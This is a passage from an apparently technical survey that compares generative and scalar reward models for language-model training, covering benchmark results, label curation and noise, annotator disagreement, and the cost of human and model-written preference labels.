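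The starting model then imitates the selected critiques and goes through a final round of reinforcement learning on hard cases. The formula favours critiques without hesitation. This seems at odds with the Reward Reasoning Model, where training increased the signs of hesitation and accuracy still improved. A high R* also shows only that the model assigned a high probability to its own words, and the critique may still be wrong.

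### Reinforcement learning against imitation on the same labels

Chen, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on their full dataset by supervised fine-tuning, with only the correct letter as the target. The fine-tuned model averaged 77.4% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in real-world scenarios. RM-R1 averaged 81.2%. The gap was small on RewardBench (90.9% against 91.4% for RM-R1) and larger on RMB (65.9% against 73.0%).

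The two models in this comparison differ in two ways, because RM-R1 writes critiques and was also trained with reinforcement learning. After training to imitate 8,700 critiques, but before reinforcement learning, RM-R1 averaged 79.2%. Learning to write critiques thus accounts for 1.8 points of its lead, and reinforcement learning on another 64,000 pairs accounts for the other 2.0. The experiment didn't include a model trained to imitate good critiques for all of those pairs, which would have compared reinforcement learning with imitation more directly.

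Liu, Wang and colleagues come closer to that test. They drew the data for both methods from the same preference datasets and averaged the scores over RewardBench, RMB and two parts of the PPE benchmark.

| Training after general instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitation of filtered critiques | 68.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.9% |

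Reinforcement learning and imitation did equally well alone, and adding reinforcement learning after imitation improved the result by about one point. Reinforcement learning had less help, because the critiques used for imitation came from DeepSeek-V2.5, a model with 236 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also made the critiques more useful for voting. Voting over eight samples instead of using one random sample improved the fully trained model by 2.7 points and the imitation-only model by 1.5.

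The differences are smaller still in ReasonGRM. The model scored 92.0% on RewardBench after the first round of reinforcement learning, 92.1% after imitating the selected critiques, and 92.3% after the final round. RewardBench has fewer than 3,000 pairs, so a score in this range has a sampling error of about half a point, and the final round may have added nothing.

Guo, Chi and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning, not of reinforcement learning itself. They used the same starting model and data as for their reasoning model to train DirectJudge, which gives its verdict without first writing out reasons. At 32 billion parameters, DirectJudge scored 90.4% on RewardBench and the reasoning model scored 91.2%. Reasoning helped most on reasoning questions, where the reasoning model led by 98.3% to 90.9%, but that model trailed by 81.1% to 85.1% on hard chat questions.

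The results suggest that reinforcement learning produces a better judge from preference labels than training on the letters alone, and usually a slightly better one than imitating good critiques. Its clearest practical advantage is that it can produce a comparable judge without good critiques to imitate.

### Answer order and difficulty

Outcome-only reward encourages position bias if the preferred answer comes first in most training pairs. The simple remedy is to show each pair in both orders and swap the label to match. A model that always chooses A then matches the label exactly half the time. Its gains from one order and losses from the other cancel across groups, because all the rollouts in a group use the same order.

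Researchers also correct for order when they use or test the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues shuffle the answers before each sample from DeepSeek-GRM, so that a preference for one position tends to cancel out in the vote. DeepSeek-GRM scores each answer individually but reads them all in the same prompt, so their order can still affect the scores. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, test pairwise judges in both orders and average the results. Averaging gives a fairer measurement but leaves the bias in the model. Judging each answer in a separate prompt removes the influence of order entirely, but the model then can't compare the answers side by side.

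The other common refinement is to choose pairs by difficulty, because easy pairs waste rollouts. If each rollout on a pair has a 90% chance of matching the label, all the rollouts in a group of eight will match 43% of the time, and the group will then provide no training signal. Smaller groups are wasted more often. DeepSeek-GRM was trained with groups of four, in which all the rollouts would match 66% of the time at the same 90% chance. To limit the waste, Liu, Wang and colleagues removed pairs that a smaller model judged correctly in all three attempts.

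Chen, Gao and colleagues filter pairs during training. In the first round, they skip the update whenever all rollouts for a pair are right or all are wrong. GRPO would give those rollouts zero advantage anyway, so this mainly saves computation. For the final round, they keep only the pairs on which the partly trained model gets at least one verdict wrong.

Filtering for hard cases can raise the share of wrong labels. For example, a model might always pick the better answer on 800 of 1,000 pairs and give split verdicts on the other 200. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, the filter keeps the 200 split pairs, 10 of them mislabelled, and also 40 easy pairs whose wrong labels disagree with the model's correct verdicts. The filtered set then has 50 wrong labels among 240 pairs, an error rate of 21%.

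GRPO limits the harm from wrong labels, because a group that unanimously rejects a wrong label produces no update. But if one rollout in a group of eight agrees with the label, it gets an advantage of +2.65. ReasonGRM's final round raised accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions by 3.5 points and lowered it on hard chat questions by 2.6. Wrong labels are one possible cause of the drop, though the results can't distinguish them from other causes.

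### The dual-weighted objective

Feng, He and colleagues object to the accuracy reward because it records only whether a verdict matched the label. They think this discards useful structure that the Bradley–Terry model had. Their alternative keeps the written critique and brings back the Bradley–Terry formula.

Their model reads one answer at a time and writes a critique. The prompt then asks whether the response is good, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Averaging over several critiques gives *p*⁺ for the preferred answer and *p*⁻ for the rejected one, and the probability that the preferred answer wins is

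*p*⁺ / (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the average probability of "Yes" as each answer's strength. The gradient of its negative logarithm is

−[*p*⁻ / (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻)] × (∇ log *p*⁺ − ∇ log *p*⁻).

The part in square brackets is the misalignment weight, the same factor that scales the gradient for a scalar model. Each critique also has a second weight. If critique *i* leads to "Yes" with probability *p_i*, this weight is *p_i* divided by the sum of these probabilities over all critiques of the same answer.

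Suppose four critiques of the warm reply lead to "Yes" with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four critiques of the blunt reply give 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so the misalignment weight is 0.3. The most favourable critique of the warm reply has a weight of 0.9 / 2.8, or 0.32, which is more than an even share of 0.25, so training makes it more likely. The least favourable has a weight of 0.14, so it becomes less likely. Training does the opposite for the blunt reply, making the critique that led to 0.5 less likely.

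If the label had been wrong, the misalignment weight would have been 0.7 instead of 0.3. The method restores the Bradley–Terry loss's emphasis on pairs where the model disagrees with the label, which also restores the extra influence of wrong labels.

The new objective helped a lot in Feng and colleagues' tests. They trained on 14,000 to 20,000 pairs for each of three tasks and compared models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GRPO judge used the same kind of pairwise accuracy reward as RM-R1, the Reward Reasoning Model and J1, another 2025 judge.

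| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, as published | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| GRPO judge | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Dual-weighted model | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |

The misalignment weight was essential. Without it, the accuracy of a smaller model built from Llama 3.2 fell from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics, well below the 77.2% of a plain Bradley–Terry model. The GRPO judges also did substantially worse than the Bradley–Terry models, which Feng, He and colleagues attribute to treating preference prediction purely as text generation.

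That explanation doesn't fit easily with RM-R1's other results. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions in Chen, Li and colleagues' tests, yet it did little better than guessing on these pairs of mathematics solutions. The size of the gap suggests that something about the pairs or the set-up also played a part. Output format may be one factor. Feng, He and colleagues trained their own GRPO judges without preliminary fine-tuning, and they counted any accuracy below 50% as 50%, attributing such scores mostly to formatting errors. Their comparison gives serious reason for caution about training small models directly on labels with an accuracy reward, but it is weaker evidence about the 27- and 32-billion-parameter recipes, because none of the models they trained had more than 8 billion parameters.

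## The case for scalar reward models with better labels

Advocates of scalar reward models blame the models' mistakes on the labels they learn from. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this case in the most detail in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% often brought no improvement on newer benchmarks. New loss functions hadn't helped much either. Among the models built from Gemma-2-27B, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

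Adding more of the usual data doesn't help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate scalar model on each of the popular public preference datasets, and the best averaged 69.4% over seven benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9%.

If bad labels are the problem, developers can fix them once, before training, and keep a reward model that needs only one forward pass per answer.

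### How people and language models curated the data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at the company Skywork AI started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of these had prompts or answers written by language models. The pairs already had labels, so the researchers had to decide which labels to keep, discard or reverse.

The first stage began with 80,000 pairs and grew to roughly a million over eight rounds. For each pair, language models wrote a short brief covering the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities the user would want and how to judge that pair. An annotator corrected the brief, then chose the better answer. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The paper reports only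 that fewer than 500,000 pairs had full human verification. Its annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

The researchers call the human-checked labels gold and the labels from language models silver. In each round they trained a scalar model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones, then looked for more pairs like those it found difficult. If the model gave probability *p* to a gold label, they retrieved *k* similar pairs from the unverified pool, where

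*k* = 8 if *p* ≤ 0.5, and *k* = 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, if *p* > 0.5.

Each gold pair that the model got wrong therefore added eight new pairs, and each one that it got right with 70% confidence added three. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. A vote within each model, and then across the models, decided each label.

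In this way, a human label influences pairs that no annotator has seen. Language models alone agreed with the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, they agreed on 93% and 84%. People without language-model tools agreed on 81% and 76%. That comparison is slightly unfair to them because the gold annotators had used such tools.

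The second stage covered the remaining 39 million or so pairs and used no new human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage gave the existing label a probability above 0.5, the pair stayed as it was. Otherwise, language models judged it again with gold examples in the prompt. As a further filter, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a second scalar model on gold labels alone and kept only pairs whose existing label agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

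About 26 million pairs remained. People checked samples and agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of the labels that the models had reversed.

### Quality against quantity

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the 26 million pairs to train seven scalar models, based on Qwen3 or Llama 3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained an eighth, experimental model on these pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Over seven benchmarks, the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. The new 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model 85.8% and the experimental model 88.6%. The Llama model also scored 86.5% on the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Leading models of 2024 had scored below chance on those pairs.

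An experiment on an earlier version of the data separates the effect of label quality from that of label quantity. The table gives average benchmark accuracy before and after the first stage's eight rounds.

| Curation | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Reward model and language models only | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| People and models | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| People and models, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0% | 83.0% |

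The last row uses the same pairs as the first row but drops some and reverses the labels of others, and this alone made a difference of 10.8 points. By contrast, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the 80,000 seed pairs. With curated data, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

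In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which may be noise because the sets of pairs being compared already differed by up to 0.6 points. Giving annotators the briefs as well raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models raised it to 3.2. "Better labels" here means labels that somebody has checked, which takes more work than quickly choosing between two replies.

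The choice of base model also matters. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3%, 6.5 points below the Llama model of the same size.

Part of the scalar models' accuracy also comes from generative judges, which supplied many of the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested all their labelling models together as one voting judge, which averaged 86.0%, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scalar model had learned most of the voting judge's ability and could apply it in a single pass. The voting judge was still better where judging needs calculation or proof, scoring 87.8% on JudgeBench against the scalar model's 80.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, also beat the scalar model there, with 86.2%, but did worse than it on the knowledge questions.

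### Where the two kinds stand on RewardBench 2

When RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025, the best scalar models scored about the same as the best language models prompted as judges without being trained for it. The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) lists two of these judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among the leaders. They scored 77.2% and 76.5%, and a scalar model built from Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7%. Later in 2025, LMUnit, a generative reward model that tests answers against written criteria, reached 82.1%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model then scored 84.1%, and its experimental version scored 86.5%.

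*Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports a wider comparison. Its own method gives an untrained model a folder of criteria, instructions and checking tools, which the model opens as needed.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B with the evaluation folder | Untrained judge with added resources | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Untrained judge | 81.1% |
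| Qwen3.5-122B | Untrained judge | 79.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.2% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative, trained by reinforcement learning | 71.0% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Generative, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | Untrained judge | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Untrained judge | 64.7% |

The highest reported score is 90.7%, from *Open Rubric System* (February 2026), in which a language model writes criteria suited to the two answers it is comparing. *Skill-RM* lists the same system at 84.0% with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, so the result probably depends a good deal on which model applies the criteria. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), which fixed its plan before any scoring, reports 87.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and 73.2% for Qwen3-32B without further training. It used 70% of the test items, which may be why its Skywork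 score differs from the one Skywork's developers report.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers calculate them differently. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports 79.7% for an older Skywork model, but that is its accuracy on pairs, and the model gets 71.8% under the usual scoring. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain, which has only 102 of the 1,865 prompts but makes up a sixth of the official average.

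A small scalar model from 2025 was thus still close to the top in autumn 2026. Its nearest rivals are general-purpose models given good instructions, and the models trained by reinforcement learning on preference labels are well behind. Part of that gap may arise because the benchmark involves choosing among four answers, while RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model were trained to compare two at a time. The comparison with frontier judges is also out of date, because the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models scored here are all from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than those companies' current models.

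### Reasoning as a hidden variable

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scalar output but lets the model reason first. CLoud, the 2024 model that writes a critique and then a score, was trained to imitate critiques. Lee and colleagues object that imitation doesn't ensure that a critique helps the scalar layer. They instead train their model, LatentRM, to write reasoning that makes the scores more accurate.

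LatentRM has two parts, a generator and a scalar part, which start as copies of the same language model. The generator reads a prompt with all its candidate answers, writes criteria, assesses each answer and gives it a score out of ten. The scalar part reads the prompt, the answers and the generator's text. Just before each written score, a linear layer turns the scalar part's internal representation into a number, which is the reward for that answer.

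Call the prompt and answers *x*, the critique *z* and the labelled preference *y*. The dataset contains *x* and *y* but no correct *z*, so Lee and colleagues treat the critique as a hidden variable. Ideally, training would maximize the probability of the label averaged over all the critiques the generator might write. That is hard to optimize directly, so they maximize a lower bound:

log E[P(*y* | *x*, *z*)] ≥ E[log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)],

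where E is the average over the generator's critiques. The standard way to get a tighter bound would train another network to write critiques after seeing the label. They rejected this because it costs more and might teach the network to justify any label it was given.

For a pair of answers, P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the Bradley–Terry probability. The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to longer lists by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining answer. The scalar part learns by ordinary gradient steps on this probability. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward for a critique is the logarithm of the probability that the scalar part assigns to the label given that critique.

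In the example of the panicking user, suppose four critiques lead the scalar part to give the warm reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The logarithms are −0.11, −0.22, −0.51 and −1.20, with a mean of −0.51. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.41, +0.29, 0 and −0.69. An accuracy reward would have given the first three critiques the same reward. LatentRM also keeps learning when every critique leads to the right choice, as long as some lead to more confidence than others. The drawback is that wrong labels regain some of their influence. If the label had favoured the blunt reply, the largest absolute advantage would have been 1.01 instead of 0.69.

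Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 43,000 prompts, after removing the 40% of their data whose labels small networks could most easily predict from surface features of the text. LatentRM scored 82.8% on RM-Bench, against 75.7% for a plain scalar model trained on the same data. On PPE Correctness, which uses questions with known answers, it scored 72.1% against 65.8%. It also beat a generative model trained on the same data, and policies trained with it did better in the researchers' tests.

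Most of the gain comes from giving the scalar layer a critique as input. A version that trained the two parts with separate objectives scored 81.7% and 71.9%, so the new objective added 1.1 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences that small could be chance. LatentRM also ranked the safety examples in its own test set less accurately than the plain scalar model did.

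LatentRM's results suggest that reasoning can replace a large number of labels. The Skywork model built from Qwen3-4B learned from 26 million pairs, about 600 times as many examples as LatentRM, and scored 81.6% on RM-Bench and 74.7% on PPE Correctness. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, LatentRM scored 81.3% and the Skywork model 67.9%. The two models started from different versions of Qwen3-4B, so the comparison is rough. LatentRM lacks the main practical advantage of scalar models because it has to write a critique before scoring. Its scalar part also often corrects the generator's written scores, so a person who reads the critique may see a ranking that differs from the actual rewards.

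### Human labels and unfamiliar tasks

Curation reduces the share of pairs that people must label, but it still starts from human labels. Without them, Liu, Zeng and colleagues reached 74.2% instead of 79.0%, and they report no satisfactory results from fully automatic curation. They couldn't afford to run it at scale with the newest reasoning models, so better labelling models might narrow the gap.

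Their annotators also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner too, and suspect this helps explain their scores. High accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence of how well a model judges replies over which reasonable people differ. On a private set of human judgements, their best-performing standard model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o, but this was the company's own test.

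Results on longer answers give a more direct reason for doubt. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), scalar models again took the top places, but the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 74.9% and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 71.5%. On RewardBench 2, the larger model had led by more than nine points. The 2024 Skywork model built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 68.2% on the long-form test. The new data therefore raised the score by 3.3 points there, compared with 12.3 on RewardBench 2. The two benchmarks may differ in how much room they leave for improvement, but the large gain on RewardBench 2 didn't carry over in full to the long-form test.

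Researchers could also train a generative reward model on better labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained only scalar models on their 26 million pairs, so their results can't separate the benefit of the labels from any benefit of the scalar form.

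## What preference labels cost and how many are used

Published prices for one human preference label range from $0.10 to about $1.50. The prices differ partly because some researchers report what they paid their own annotators, while others use a price list.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on people's preferences with training on a language model's, estimates that a human label costs $0.67. At the time, Google Cloud charged between $90 and $129 to classify 1,000 blocks of 50 words, or about 11 cents a block. A Reddit post and two summaries of it totaled 304 words on average, which would cost $0.67 to classify at that rate. The estimate scales up a list price for text classification by length and isn't based on what anyone paid for preferences. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) reuses it as the price of a human label.

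Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate a cost of $1.30 to $1.55 per sample. They took a project reported in 2022, which had paid its crowd workers at least $60,000, and divided that sum by the number of samples collected. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that their Skywork annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, their 80,000 to 120,000 labels would have cost $8,000 to $84,000.

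The table below also includes figures from *HRLAIF* (2024), which gives prices in yuan for comparing chatbot answers, and from two studies of simpler labeling tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) covers hate-speech labels, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers labels for opinions in text.

| Reported by | Item | Price with people | Price with a language model |
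|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | Pair of summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 (GPT-4) |
| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | Pair of answers | ¥6.3 for three annotators | About ¥0.01 (GPT-3.5) |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Pair of answers | $0.10–0.70 | Not given |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026 | One comment | $0.083 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, 2026 | One text | £0.41 for three annotators | $0.0025 (self-hosted model) to $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
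| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Pair of answers or summaries | $1.30–1.55 | $0.01–0.02 (open models) |

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, recommended pay of $12 an hour. At about that wage, the 8.3 cents for a hate-speech label pays for 25 seconds of work.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA commissioned. The average conversation has 2,638 characters and each of the two answers has 1,695, so a preference pair and its conversation total about 1,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes four minutes, which costs 80 cents at $12 an hour, not including time spent checking facts.

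Buyers also pay for work they can't use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret "they", had to disregard the data from 23 of its 41 crowd workers. This raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

Prices for expert labels are much harder to find. Wang, Zeng and colleagues required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code. They describe how the companies that supplied the annotators set pay, but give no amounts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) seems to put expert annotation at $1 to $50 per item, which is too wide a range to use for budgeting.

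### Labels written by language models

The six cents per pair in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* covered two GPT-4 judgements, one in each order, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. By 2026, Banerjee and colleagues could generate both answers with a small open model and collect 32 votes on them from a larger one for one or two cents. Long reasoning by an expensive model removes much of the saving over human labels. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens, compared with about $0.55 for three crowd workers.

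Cheap preference labels are useful only if they train the reward model to predict roughly what people prefer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested scalar reward models on held-out human preferences. Those trained on human labels scored 79.3% on summaries and 76.0% on helpful dialogue, while those trained on AI labels scored 74.2% and 67.8%. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model performed almost equally well. Human raters preferred the AI-labelled policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-labelled policy. For helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64%.

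Labels written by a model can be no better than that model. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 gave the right preference on only 56% of mathematics questions with simple prompting and 80% with a multi-stage procedure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues object to GPT-4's labels because GPT-4 scores only 86.0% on RewardBench and tends to prefer its own answers. They add that OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of the resulting datasets.

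Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. For $100, a developer gets 76 human-labelled pairs or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and never caught up on summarization.

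That result supports the synthetic data as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the labels alone. The synthetic pairs contained newly written answers, while the human datasets had their own, often older answers. Since the models learned to imitate those answers, better writing could have helped as much as better labelling. A language model also judged the final comparisons.

### Who labelled the training sets

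Many datasets described as labelled contain few human choices. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined eight open datasets into 700,000 labelled pairs. The eight include UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, neither of which relies on human choices. The Skywork collection of 2024, which later projects reused, mixes human-labelled and model-labelled datasets.

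| Generative reward model | Labelled examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-DPO, general version (2024) | 61,000 pairs | GPT-4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM (2025) | 237,000 for reinforcement learning | Existing preference datasets |
| RM-R1 (2025) | 64,000 pairs for reinforcement learning | Partly the Skywork collection, which mixes people and models |
| Reward Reasoning Model (2025) | About 420,000 pairs | A rule for 180,000, GPT-4o for 80,000, existing collections for 160,000 |
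| HelpSteer3 generative model (2025) | Up to 40,476 pairs | People, three to five per pair |
| PrivacyAlign generative model (2026) | 1,150 pairs | People, two to six per pair |

The two sets labelled entirely by people are the smallest in the table. The last row comes from *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), in which people judged which of two actions by an AI assistant better respected someone's privacy.

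The large totals therefore show that developers who wanted hundreds of thousands of labels mostly turned to rules, models and old datasets, not that reinforcement learning needs that many human labels. How accuracy changes with the number of labels is a separate question. Some companies still pay for human labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had the strongest models.

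### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two human-labelled datasets that still included the disputed pairs. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which all the preferences were slight. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either.

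Most of the disagreements between annotators came from differences in taste. Length played a part in 38% of those sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Paying for more careful annotators would settle some of the disagreements about errors but would do little about differences in taste.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Without filtering, κ is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3, but they calculated it after keeping the three closest judgements of each pair and removing pairs on which even those three were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024) followed a similar procedure, and its κ for helpfulness ratings rose from a low initial value to 0.706.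 These high values measure agreement on the labels kept after filtering, so they are little guide to how often people agree on an ordinary pair.

Disagreement puts a ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose that in every pair a share *q* of annotators prefers the more popular answer. Two annotators chosen at random then agree with probability

*a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which gives *q* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

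A perfect reward model, one that always picks the more popular answer, matches a single annotator's label with probability *q*. Under GRPO, flipping a label exactly reverses the update, so the average update towards the popular answer is 2*q* − 1 times what it would be with clean labels.

Banerjee and colleagues report two agreement rates that can be used in the formula. Two of the researchers independently compared 50 pairs of chat answers and 50 pairs of summaries. They agreed on 80% of the chat pairs and 60% of the summary pairs.

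| Agreement between two annotators | Perfect model's match with one label | Perfect model's match with a majority of three | Training signal left with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 77% |
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 45% |

These ceilings are on the high side because they assume that people disagree equally often on every pair. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the highest rate at which a model can match a single label falls to the agreement rate, 80% or 60%. A model that scores above its ceiling on a large test has probably learned something about how the labels were made, such as a particular annotator's habits.

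Asking three people instead of one triples the cost of a label. If two annotators agree 80% of the time, using three cuts the share of labels that go against the popular answer from 11% to 4%. It doesn't help when opinion on a pair is evenly split, because there is no popular answer. Tamber and colleagues saved money by collecting at least two judgements for each training pair and three for each test pair, then asking more people only when there was no clear majority. They collected 3,516 judgements for 1,350 pairs, or 2.6 each, with pairwise agreement of 78.1%.

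Since benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, even a high score says very little about cases like the necklace question.

### Law, video and other difficult cases

General-purpose annotation often leaves out the subjects where expert judgement matters most. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. A developer who wants labels for those subjects has to commission them separately.

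In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test of legal answers in Chinese. Annotators with legal knowledge first wrote criteria for what a sound answer must contain. About 30 language models then answered the questions, and a rule or a commercial model scored the answers against the criteria. A person checked every selected pair of answers, and the researchers kept the 1,331 pairs on which the person and the automatic score agreed. Prompts for drafting tasks, such as indictments and defence pleadings, are about 27 times as long as those for legal knowledge, so each comparison takes far more reading.

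In a second check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with the automatic labels 80% of the time, or 86% excluding ties. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.9% on the benchmark, so a much higher score would be hard to interpret.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 70.9% on these legal pairs, compared with 84.1% on RewardBench 2. Huang and colleagues suspect that reward models trained on general preferences do poorly here because good legal preference data is scarce. But when they trained on legal data, the gains were small and inconsistent, which weakens that explanation.

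Labels for images and video can cost more because of the time annotators need to examine them. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues train one reward model for four tasks, one of which involves deciding which of two generated videos better fits a caption. Annotators can't skim a video as they would a paragraph. If each clip lasts 30 seconds, watching both once costs 20 cents at $12 an hour, and a careful annotator will probably watch them again. When the task is to judge written answers about an image, the annotator has to check each claim against the picture. Wang, Huo and colleagues consider large new collections of image and video labels prohibitively expensive, and train first on 400,000 text pairs instead.

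For less widely used languages, the main difficulty is finding annotators. HelpSteer3 covers 13 languages besides English, with Chinese accounting for 30% of the non-English pairs and Indonesian for 2%. It has no coding questions in languages other than English, which would need annotators who know both the language and programming.

### Labels against computing

Wang, Zeng and colleagues report how much computing they used to train on HelpSteer3, so the price of the labels can be compared with the price of training on them. The costs below are for a set of the same size, 40,476 pairs, assuming that each human judgement takes five minutes and that crowd workers earn $12 an hour. The expert wage of $60 an hour is a guess. The two machine prices come from the 2026 estimates above.

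| Labeller | Price per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, 32 votes | $0.02 | $800 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, one judgement | $0.36 | $15,000 |
| One crowd worker | $1 | $40,000 |
| Four crowd workers | $4 | $162,000 |
| Four experts | $20 | $810,000 |

The human totals leave out platform fees, management and rejected work. If the buyer had to discard as large a share of the work as the pronoun study did, the four crowd workers would cost about $369,000.

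Training a generative reward model on the whole dataset with GRPO took 3,264 hours on a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. A scalar model took 30 hours. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* gives a 2024 Amazon price of $32.77 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, an older chip. At that price, the generative model would cost about $107,000 to train and the scalar model about $1,000. Current H100 prices will differ, so these figures show only the rough scale.

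Reinforcement learning costs about $2.64 per pair in the dataset. Labels from four crowd workers or from experts cost more than that. With a single crowd label per pair, computing costs more than twice as much as labelling, and with an open model's labels it costs over 100 times as much. In both of these cases, a developer would save more by shortening the training than by using fewer labels. For the scalar model, computing costs less than three cents per pair, far less than any human label.

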